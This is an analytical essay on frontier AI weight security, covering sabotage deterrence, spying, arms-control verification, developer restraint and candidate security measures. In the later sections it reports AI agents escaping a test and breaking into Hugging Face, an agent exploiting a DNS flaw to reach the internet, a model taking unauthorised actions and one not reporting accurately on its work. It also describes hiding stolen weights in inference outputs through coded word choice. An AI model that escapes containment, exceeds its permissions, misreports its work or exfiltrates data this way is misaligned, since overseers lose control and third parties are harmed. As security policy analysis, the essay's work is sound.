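| The leader has stopped theft | 30% | 50% | 15 | Yes |
| The leader has stopped theft and made sabotage harder | 30% | 25% | 7.5 | No |

In this example, stopping theft leads the rival to attack unless the data centres are also protected against sabotage. A leader that secures the weights before reinforcing the data centres therefore goes through a period when its rival can no longer steal the weights but can still attack. A rival that sees the reinforcement under way may also attack before the builders finish.

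Hendrycks and Khoja accept something like the second half of the dilemma, writing that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they can no longer hope to disrupt rivals' projects or steal their best models.

There is little sign of such desperation so far. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual, and care about using AI widely as well as having the best model. If that is right, Beijing's estimate of *d* is low, and a moderate improvement in security is unlikely to provoke an attack. The same improvement could become more dangerous if Chinese leaders came to agree with Aschenbrenner about what superintelligence would do.

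Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to build superintelligence without a significant risk of war. Its rivals might not understand the technology's importance, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but they think the energy use, construction and movements of researchers would reveal it. Or China might think its chance of winning was good enough that it didn't need to attack, but that would mean a very close race, which would leave almost nothing for safety.

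Under Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, a long lead frightens the rival, which is a problem for anyone who, like tlevin, wants the leader to have such a lead and spend it on safety. The leader could avoid this only by convincing the rival that it would use the lead to be careful, so the rival would have to see some of what the leader is doing.

### How much an agreement has to reveal

Katzke and Futerman would prefer that nobody build superintelligence. They describe the choice of whether to build it as a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. They give these payoffs for one state:

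| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival is holding back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%, so even poor verification would be enough. But this assumes that mutual restraint is worth 10. If it were worth only 3, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival was holding back.

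The chance to steal would raise the 0 in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table. If it rose to 0.5, a state would need only about 6% confidence in its rival.

Spying can matter more. In another example from the same paper, the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. If a good spy reported that China's chance was really 5%, holding back would be safer, while a report of 40% would strengthen the case for building.

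Inspections could provide this information openly, but few governments like to be inspected. Katzke and Futerman explain this reluctance by drawing on Coe and Vaynman's paper about why arms control is so rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that it endangers the state. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base has no forbidden missiles may also learn which other weapons are there.

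According to later work by Vaynman and Volpe, this is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI in general has both problems, so Katzke and Futerman don't expect a treaty covering all of it. They think a superintelligence project is different, because satellites could see its enormous data centres, and no economy would depend on superintelligence before it existed. States could also keep the training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors of the clusters would learn little about the military systems. They concede that this would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

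They are probably too optimistic about telling the two apart. Anthropic sells its best models to thousands of large customers while planning for AI that improves itself, and it would be hard to say when such a company's ordinary product had become a superintelligence project. A treaty would need to limit some activity within the company, and inspectors would need to see inside its buildings.

Better protection against theft could help here, because a government that is sure inspectors can't leave with the weights or the training methods can safely show them more. Security that protects the weights but also keeps every inspector out would have the opposite effect.

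### Whether the threat would work

MAIM depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, doubts that they would. The most visible signs of progress are chips, computing power and data centres, but *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost much less and needed much less infrastructure than American frontier models.

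Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a nationwide cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence and begin sabotage. Or it might miss a new kind of model. Each state also has a reason to spread false information that understates its progress, since this makes an attack less likely.

A state needs spies inside a rival's labs to detect a better algorithm. Arnold notes that spying to follow a rival's progress differs only slightly from stealing secrets to overtake that rival. A spy who learns enough about a training method to judge its importance may also have learned enough to copy it. Deterrence by sabotage may therefore require weak protection for the research secrets that help a rival developer most.

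Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their strategy includes inspections to improve visibility. That is true, but a false alarm is more dangerous if states have agreed that sabotage is a normal response to an alarm.

Progress might also be too fast for sabotage to work. Hendrycks and Khoja's proposed threshold for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI. They report that another critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. They answer that most projections give months to years. The AI Futures Project's figure of 18 months, which Gan used as the starting point for his model, fits that range. But a rival may notice the recursion only halfway through, which would leave it much less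 than 18 months to respond.

Not everyone would recognise the threshold, either. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. A developer can hand its research over to AI one task at a time, and no single step seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja say a threshold can deter without being precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They never said how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack.

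But the same example also supports their critics. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy of 2018, which contained a similar threat, to show why China might not dare to sabotage an American data centre. If a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it may also protect a data centre. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on would be empty. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that as governments understand the danger, they will come to see sabotage as self-defence. That would be a large change, because governments now treat training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage.

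Finally, sabotage may fail, or may only delay a project. The victim can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that a few attacks on the chip supply could do lasting damage, though that would delay a project more than end it.

Even reliable sabotage might not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, argue that a state which stops its own project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it. (Hendrycks and Khoja quote the passage in their reply.) The racing state will therefore go ahead if

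*(1 − q) × W > q × C*

where *q* is again the chance that sabotage works, *W* is the gain from winning and *C* is the extra cost of being sabotaged compared with stopping voluntarily. If *C* is zero, racing always pays unless sabotage is certain to work. If *C* is a tenth of *W*, sabotage has to succeed at least 91% of the time. If *C* equals *W*, half the time is enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a state determined to race. Mild early sabotage would warn that state off the riskiest methods, and protecting itself against heavier attacks would take money and time. If it kept racing, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". This reply makes *C* larger, but only by threatening heavier attacks, which are the most likely to lead to war. It is also weaker than the original claim, which was that MAIM would prevent a race, not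 just slow one.

*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, a LessWrong post, goes further and says that MAIM never reaches a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone. That seems too strong. If an attack would be worthwhile for the rival and racing would not be worthwhile for the leader, both can sensibly hold back. But both conditions depend on *q*, which nobody has measured, and two governments with different guesses may each think the other is bluffing.

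### Hardening projects against attack

Mazarr would do the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. He says nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, whereas MAIM makes a first strike the policy. Under his "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also reinforce, disperse and conceal its infrastructure to make attack unattractive. Both would keep developing AI and learn as much as possible about the other's development. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also at RAND, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

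This depends on superintelligence arriving gradually. Mazarr expects many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, with no single moment when one country could take control of everything. In that case, a state that is behind can safely wait. But if recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into domination within months, a heavily secured American project would be what China feared most, and a promise from Washington would hardly be enough to reassure it. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden, heavily secured race would invite panic.

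Mazarr's plan also contains a conflict, because each country would be hiding its own AI while trying to see the other's. But a country can make sabotage harder without adding to its rival's uncertainty, by reinforcing a data centre in full view and letting inspectors in.

### What each argument needs to be weak

An argument about security in general often turns out to concern only theft, spying or sabotage.

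| Argument | Needs weak protection against | Needs strong protection against |
|---|---|---|
| Theft makes winning worth less (Jordan) | Theft by rivals | |
| A long lead leaves time for safety (tlevin) | | Theft by rivals |
| Rivals who can check on each other stay calmer (Habryka) | Spying | |
| MAIM (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Spying and sabotage by states | Theft by terrorists |
| A secure project invites attack (Katzke and Futerman) | Sabotage | Theft by rivals |
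| Resilient Equilibrium (Mazarr) | Spying | Sabotage |

MAIM could still work even if no state could steal weights, as long as states could watch and disable each other's projects. But a commenter who seems to have worked on the paper wanted to keep projects vulnerable to theft as well. He replied to Wildeford and Delaney that stealing weights is arguably a way of maiming a project, because it narrows the gap between the two states.

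Theft and sabotage both narrow the gap between rival states, but sabotage also delays progress at the frontier of AI. If the leader is 12 months ahead, sabotage that sets it back six months halves the gap. Theft can close the gap without delaying either state. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI should therefore prefer sabotage to theft, provided the sabotage doesn't start a war.

Some security measures address only part of the problem, and some make another part worse. Limiting how fast data can leave the machines does little to prevent spying or sabotage. Dividing knowledge among employees removes the warning that MAIM depends on. Keeping spare copies of the weights at several sites protects against sabotage but gives thieves more places to steal them from.

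Network security strong enough to keep a foreign intelligence service from copying a developer's weights will usually also keep it from reading test results or quietly corrupting a training run. These are the mild responses in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, and without them a frightened rival has little left except a blockade or a missile strike. A government that wants its developers to be this secure should offer rivals some other way to check on them before the work is complete.

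## Whether insecurity makes developers hold back dangerous capabilities

A developer that expects thieves to copy its model might decide not to give the model dangerous abilities. Jordan raised this possibility in the postscript to *Hot Take*, in one sentence and without an example. If he is right, weak security prevents some misuse, and better security could increase misuse by making developers comfortable adding dangerous abilities they would otherwise have left out.

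Five things have to be true of the developer for this to happen.

1. It knows that its security is weak.
2. It expects somebody to steal the model and do serious harm with it.
3. It would suffer enough from that harm to care.
4. It can leave the dangerous ability out without ruining the rest of the model.
5. It doesn't expect a rival to build the same thing anyway.

How much holding back reduces the danger from theft also depends on the form it takes. If a developer never builds a capability, thieves can't steal it. If it finishes the model two months late, a thief has the capability for two months less before an open-weight model matches it, unless the open-weight model is delayed too. Keeping a finished model unreleased stops customers from misusing it, but thieves can still steal it. Theft is slightly harder in that case because the developer needs fewer copies of the weights and can keep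 them offline.

### How much restraint would make up for weak security

Suppose again that a measure cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 4%, and that secure developers never hold back. An insecure developer refrains from building a share *h* of the dangerous capabilities it could build. Insecurity then leads to less misuse if

*10% × (1 − h) < 4%*, which means *h > 1 − 4/10 = 60%*

So the measure backfires only if insecure developers refrain from building dangerous capabilities more than 60% of the time, which means the measure would have to lead them to build more than two and a half times as much dangerous capability as before.

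A smaller security improvement has a lower threshold for backfiring. One that cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 8% backfires if insecurity had been making developers hold back more than 20% of dangerous capabilities and the improvement removes all of that restraint. But a developer is unlikely to abandon its caution because the risk fell by two percentage points.

The share *h* should weight each capability by its danger. If one capability in ten accounts for 70% of the danger, a developer can meet the threshold by refusing to build that one, even if it builds the other nine. Secure developers may sometimes hold back too, which raises the threshold. If they hold back 20% of the time, insecure developers have to hold back more than 68% of the time.

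An insecure developer would need a long delay to match the effect of the security measure. With an open-weight lag of four months, the measure cuts a thief's expected time with the model from 0.4 months to 0.16. Without it, the developer would have to finish 2.4 months late, which is 60% of the lag, to get the same result. If the lag is 12 months, it would have to finish more than seven months late. The delay would probably have to be even longer in practice, because open-weight developers learn from the frontier and would likely fall behind schedule too.

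The 60% figure also doesn't count the benefits people lose when a developer leaves a capability out of a model. A model with enough knowledge of viruses to help make one may also help make a vaccine. The next table includes these benefits as a share of the harm a theft would do.

| Benefit of the capability | How often an insecure developer must refrain |
|---|---|
| None | More than 60% |
| 1% of the harm from a theft | More than 67% |
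| 2% | More than 75% |
| 3% | More than 86% |
| 4% or more | No amount is enough |

In the last row, a secure developer can build the capability and produce at least as much benefit as expected harm. An insecure developer can at best avoid the harm by not building it, which also gives up the benefit. Jordan's suggestion therefore works best for capabilities that are very dangerous and have little other use.

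### What developers know about their own security

The large developers have acknowledged in writing that some attackers could steal from them. Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), is meant to protect them against most attackers. AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, points out that the standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with state-level resources. The blog judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were planning only security levels SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI. DeepMind recommended roughly SL4 for when AI does AI research with almost no human involvement.

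All three companies kept building, even though they knew a determined state could breach their security. But they may have expected little misuse from states, and Jordan's suggestion applies only if a developer fears that thieves would misuse its model.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the ASL-3 standard aims to prevent misuse partly by protecting model weights from theft. On 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers the standard has to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In its list of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes a "minor revision" that excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state.

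AI Lab Watch thinks the exception probably covers many employees. An outside hacker can often take over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its employees from stealing weights may not be able to stop hackers either. The blog presumes that Anthropic made the change because it couldn't meet the old standard. Outsiders can't check this, and Anthropic argued that theft adds little to the risk that amateurs will make biological weapons.

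If the presumption is right, Anthropic relaxed the requirement when it could instead have delayed the model or quickly improved its security. That is close to a direct test of Jordan's suggestion, with theft as the danger, and Anthropic did not hold back. If the presumption is wrong, the case is weaker evidence, but there is still no sign that Anthropic left any ability out of Claude Opus 4 because an employee might steal the model.

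### Who would pay for the misuse

A developer might expect theft and misuse and still build a dangerous capability, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a theft would do $100 billion of harm on average, and the developer would bear a tenth of it through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. The capability's expected cost to the developer is then $1 billion if the chance of theft is 10%, and $400 million if it is 4%. A developer that cares only about money builds the capability if the profit exceeds this expected cost.

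| Profit from the capability | 10% chance of theft | 4% chance of theft | Change in expected harm from better security |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | Not built | Not built | None |
| $700 million | Not built | Built | $4 billion more |
| $2 billion | Built | Built | $6 billion less |

The middle row is the case that Jordan has in mind. Better security does harm there, because it makes a dangerous capability profitable. In the bottom row the developer builds the capability either way, and security only makes it safer. For the harm to outweigh the good, capabilities like the one in the middle row would have to be at least one and a half times as common as those in the bottom row. (This is the 60% again, since three in every five would then be in the middle row.)

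The problem also depends on the developer bearing only part of the harm from misuse. A developer that bore none of it would build every capability regardless of the risk of theft, so better security would only reduce misuse. If the developer bore all of the harm, it would build a capability only when the profit exceeded the whole expected harm, and making theft less likely would not make things worse. Making developers bear more of the harm would therefore address Jordan's worry more directly than leaving them insecure.

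Cyber capability is probably in the bottom row. Models that write and repair software well are also good at finding its flaws, and an expected loss of $1 billion wouldn't make a company as large as Anthropic give up its best product. A specialised skill in virology might earn much less, so if the risk of theft ever changes what a developer builds, that is more likely to happen in biology.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

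OpenAI had a written rule similar to Jordan's suggestion. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls a model's cyber capability Critical if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. If a model reached that level, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2023 version also ruled out further development above a certain level of risk, and required security to stop anyone from copying the most dangerous models.

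The rule became relevant in August 2026. The month before, a group of OpenAI's models that had escaped from a test had got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not notice for a week, according to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a different model that was still in development. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue.

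OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on the latest models meant for release. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying that people could not proceed with their work until it met the requirements, however long that took.

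OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. In 2025, the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Theft was a small part of the reason for all this. The steps announced on 7 August included better protection and encryption for the weights, alongside isolated test environments and monitoring. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names malicious use and the model doing harm by itself as the two dangers its safeguards had to cover, not theft. The protections against malicious users are mostly refusals, filters and closer monitoring of risky accounts, which work on OpenAI's own service but not on a stolen copy. The network controls are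 mainly meant to stop the models from getting out, though they probably also make theft harder, since a cluster without an internet connection is harder to attack.

So a kind of insecurity did make OpenAI hold back, and the company resumed once its security improved. Jordan's mechanism should work this way, except that the danger was escape rather than theft, and OpenAI had just seen an escape happen. OpenAI also didn't leave anything unbuilt. Its 27-day delay was well short of the 2.4 months needed to make up for the weaker security in the earlier example. The company also deactivated an unreleased model that had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it had already built that model, and a thief could still take a copy unless OpenAI deleted them all.

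A second stop followed in September, after an agent in training exploited a flaw in the DNS configuration (DNS translates website names into addresses) and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic also paused some of its training after Claude took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company said it wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs models.

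Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited an open letter in which AI executives and researchers asked for a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wished that next time the companies would pause before losing control of something. Neither explanation involves the risk of theft.

The companies also kept some finished models from the public. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems told CBS News that the model did not stay well enough within the limits of its tasks or report accurately enough on its work (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* adds that OpenAI would not say whether it planned to keep testing the model internally.

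Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to approved organisations, which let defenders such as Mozilla use a powerful hacking tool while keeping it from ordinary customers. But a thief who copied the weights in the spring would have had an unusually long lead over anyone relying on open-weight models. A developer that mainly feared theft would have had more reason to leave the model unfinished than to finish it and restrict access.

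### Developers who publish their weights

Developers of open-weight models make a good test because they know that strangers will get the weights and that anyone can remove the safeguards. If insecurity makes developers hold back dangerous capabilities, these developers should hold back the most.

Some developers do leave out dangerous capabilities. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world. The institute excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data, and the model was poor at working with them. This is the clearest case of a developer not building a capability because anyone would be able to use it. The exclusion was only partly effective, because Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, recovered some of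 the missing ability by training Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans.

OpenAI took similar care with gpt-oss, the open-weight language models published in August 2025. It filtered dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons from the training data. In July it had postponed the release to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI's framework requires testers to imitate what attackers could do with the access they will have, which includes further training when the weights are published. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It still did not reach the level that OpenAI calls High, one below Critical, and OpenAI then published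 the models.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on it from scratch. The models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about it. But they could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool, so filtering protects less against an attacker who already has the right documents. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger and may be able to work out from ordinary biology what the filter removed.

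Nobody seems to have done the same for hacking. Hacking skills would be hard to remove, because repairing a flaw in a program also requires understanding it. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 with its hacking skills intact, and by the earlier calculation the company's two-week delay was far too short to offset much misuse.

Even when strangers are certain to get the weights, developers mostly build dangerous capabilities anyway. They leave out some biology, where they lose little by doing so, but keep the hacking skills, which come with the coding skills that customers want. A closed developer that faces only a 10% chance of theft has less reason to leave capabilities out.

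The comparison could still understate how much a closed developer would hold back. Companies that worry most about misuse may choose not to publish weights, so those that do publish are probably less worried than average. Most are also months behind the frontier and can tell themselves that a slightly better model already exists. Finally, an open-weight developer that discovers something alarming in a model before release can keep the weights private, but a closed developer that expects its weights to be stolen can't rely on that.

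OpenAI's framework also states that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. This is reasonable for attackers who use OpenAI's service, since filters can block requests that the model could answer, but those filters don't stop an attacker who has the weights. A developer worried about theft could both improve its security and filter its training data, so that a stolen model would be less dangerous.

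### A pause after laboratory accidents

The best example of people holding back dangerous work because of poor containment comes from virology. In gain-of-function experiments, researchers change a virus in ways that may make it deadlier or help it spread, usually to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic. In June 2014, a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention failed to kill anthrax before sending it to colleagues, who handled it without full protection. Dozens of workers may have breathed it in. The agency then disclosed that it had also shipped a mild strain of flu contaminated with a deadly one. In July, staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington.

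That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in this way, and asked researchers who already had funding to pause. The decision halted 21 projects, though the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten. Funding became available again in December 2017, under new rules for reviewing such experiments.

For three years, then, evidence of insecurity prevented some dangerous work, and better safeguards allowed it to resume. Jordan's mechanism would produce the same pattern. But the laboratories stopped because a government made them. That government paid for the research and would have taken much of the blame for an outbreak, and the researchers had no investors waiting for a product. AI companies raise their own money, so no government can stop them just by withholding grants.

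The accidents were also impossible to ignore. An anthrax scare becomes public within days, as the attack on Hugging Face did, but a spy's theft of weights may never become known. Theft is therefore much less likely than an accident to frighten a developer, or a government, into stopping. To get the restraint that Jordan describes, someone would have to convince developers that they are easy to steal from, for instance by hiring testers to break in and publishing a summary of the results.

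### When a rival would build it anyway

A developer that leaves out a dangerous capability achieves little if a competitor builds it a month later. The companies' policies contain exceptions for this situation. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to judge that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge that it is doing so, and stay more careful than the other developer. AI Lab Watch quotes Google DeepMind warning that its precautions may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

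Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its former commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. One of RAND's security levels is among the protections that now depend on what other companies do. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

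Theft did not drive this decision, and the decision did not stop Anthropic from building anything. It removed a promise to stop if Anthropic could not protect a model well enough, which might have made weak security a reason to hold back. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, and it did pause some training that summer. But a company will find it harder to resist pressure from competitors if it has not promised to pause.

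Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, reasons in a similar way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports him saying that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If he is right about China, an American developer that leaves out a capability because it might be stolen only changes who has it first.

Some people who worry about AI predict, contrary to Jordan, that fear of misuse will make developers go faster. The head of an AI company may trust himself with AGI more than he trusts his competitors or a foreign government. The more he fears misuse, the more important it seems to him to build AGI first, perhaps so that he can prepare defences before anyone else has it. He will develop models as fast as he can and release only as much as he needs to pay for the next one. Someone whose main fear is losing control of AI wants development to go more slowly,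 since haste leaves less time to make the models safe. The two disagree mostly about speed, and both would support outside audits and better protection against people who try to trick a model.

Suppose such a developer thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophic misuse if its rival wins and a 2% chance if it wins. Racing would guarantee that it wins, but would add ten percentage points to the chance of a catastrophic accident. If nobody can steal its model, winning cuts the risk of misuse by 18 points, so it races. If the rival has an even chance of stealing the model, the risk of misuse after winning is about 12% (2% plus half of 20%). Winning then cuts the risk by only eight points, and racing isn't worth the added danger. If a security measure reduced the rival's chance of theft to 25%, winning would cut the risk by 13 points, and the developer would race again.

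Here insecurity does hold the developer back, because winning is of little use if the rival gets the model too. The developer gives up the race rather than any particular capability, so thieves eventually get a similar model anyway, and whether this is good depends mostly on the danger of accidents. The numbers also depend on the developer accepting its weak security. A developer with these fears would more likely invest in better security and then race, and in Gan's model, too, developers offset added safety by racing faster.

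The release of Claude Mythos Preview fits this account, since Anthropic built a very capable model quickly and let few people use it. But Anthropic may instead have limited access only to give defenders a head start. The timing of the next model could help show which explanation is right, since a company in a hurry would start on it at once, while a cautious one might wait until it had better security.

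## Adding up the effects and choosing the next measure

A developer that already keeps criminals out gains little from another measure against them. The choice of the next measure therefore depends on which attackers the big developers can withstand now.

### How secure the developers are

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported the newest outside estimate, which places OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Rosen thinks stronger protection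 would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access, all of which could slow their work on new models.

Anthropic similarly says in its August 2026 risk report that the protections for its model weights still don't cover sophisticated insiders or the most skilled state hackers. According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic thinks no frontier developer can stop those attackers yet. OpenAI has published less. AI Lab Watch found the security standard in OpenAI's framework too vague to show which attackers it covers, and guessed that it amounted to SL2 or slightly better. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it has many layers of protection and uses AI in them.

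These estimates are only slightly higher than those from early 2024. In a talk that February, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. He had worked on security at Anthropic in 2022, when its security team was two people working part-time. By the time of the talk, the team had a few dozen people.

The companies have probably improved more than their levels on RAND's scale suggest. The scale measures defences against attackers who are also improving, so a developer that changed nothing would move down it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), for example, describes AI as having removed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individual hackers.

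### What the law requires

None of the main laws on frontier AI sets a RAND level. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the models and their hardware "adequate" cybersecurity. Developers can show they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Under the Code, a developer sets a security goal in which it names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects.

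This leaves many decisions to the developer. METR (2025) published a sample framework, based mainly on the Code, that gives example wording for some parts and leaves others blank. The Code contains one sensible exception, for a model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't say how good the protection must be. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A developer has to report a theft of weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury, so it wouldn't have to report a foreign spy who copied a model and used it discreetly.

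New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish how they protect their models. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the US National Security Agency, told the Financial Times that the labs should "be required to do a lot more". A company that is alone in paying for better security falls behind its competitors, and a requirement for all developers would reduce that obstacle. But AI Lab Watch points out that a company can't prove how secure it is, so each will suspect the others of cutting corners. A law that set a minimum level of security would need inspectors who could test whether companies met it.

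### What each measure would add

The table compares five possible next measures. The figures for SL5 combine estimates by Jeffrey and AI Lab Watch, and the other costs and times are rough judgements.

| Measure | Attackers it helps to stop | Cost and time | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits and insider vetting | Disgruntled employees, planted applicants, hackers who take over an employee's account | Low to moderate; months | Misuse, and racing if it keeps research secrets from spies |
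| Limits on outgoing data | Criminals and other thieves in a hurry | Low; months | Misuse |
| Inference verification | Patient thieves who control the machines that answer customers, including some states | Little extra computing power; perhaps a year | Racing, and misuse if the open-weight lag is short |
| Confidential computing | Intruders and staff at cloud providers and hosting companies | Moderate to high; one to three years | Both |
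| SL5 facilities | The best intelligence services | Perhaps a third of the budget; two to five years | Racing |

Developers have already started on the first two. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walls off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles, and Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence to watch for risks among its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company says it expects people with false identities to keep applying for jobs and warns that states or competitors may put pressure on employees after they join. A background check can't prevent that, but Anthropic already has a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights, which makes it harder for one employee under pressure to steal them.

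But a developer that vets its own staff carefully can still miss much larger groups. For eleven months, until April 2026, roughly 50,000 people who gave feedback on Claude for outside vendors used it without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Only the vendors had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse, according to ai.rud.is. That April, contractors at other vendors also obtained a key that gave access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks.

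Nobody accessed the weights in either case, so no protection against theft would have helped. Closing such gaps costs little compared with any measure in the table and may prevent more misuse, so a funder should ask about them first.

### Slowing a thief down

A limit on outgoing data has to leave room for the answers that customers pay for. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer's data centres often exchange hundreds of gigabytes a day with users. A thief who controls the machines that answer customers can hide pieces of the weights in the answers, for example by choosing between two equally suitable words according to a code. If the weights take up a terabyte and a terabyte of traffic leaves each day, the thief could copy the whole model in about a day without exceeding the limit.

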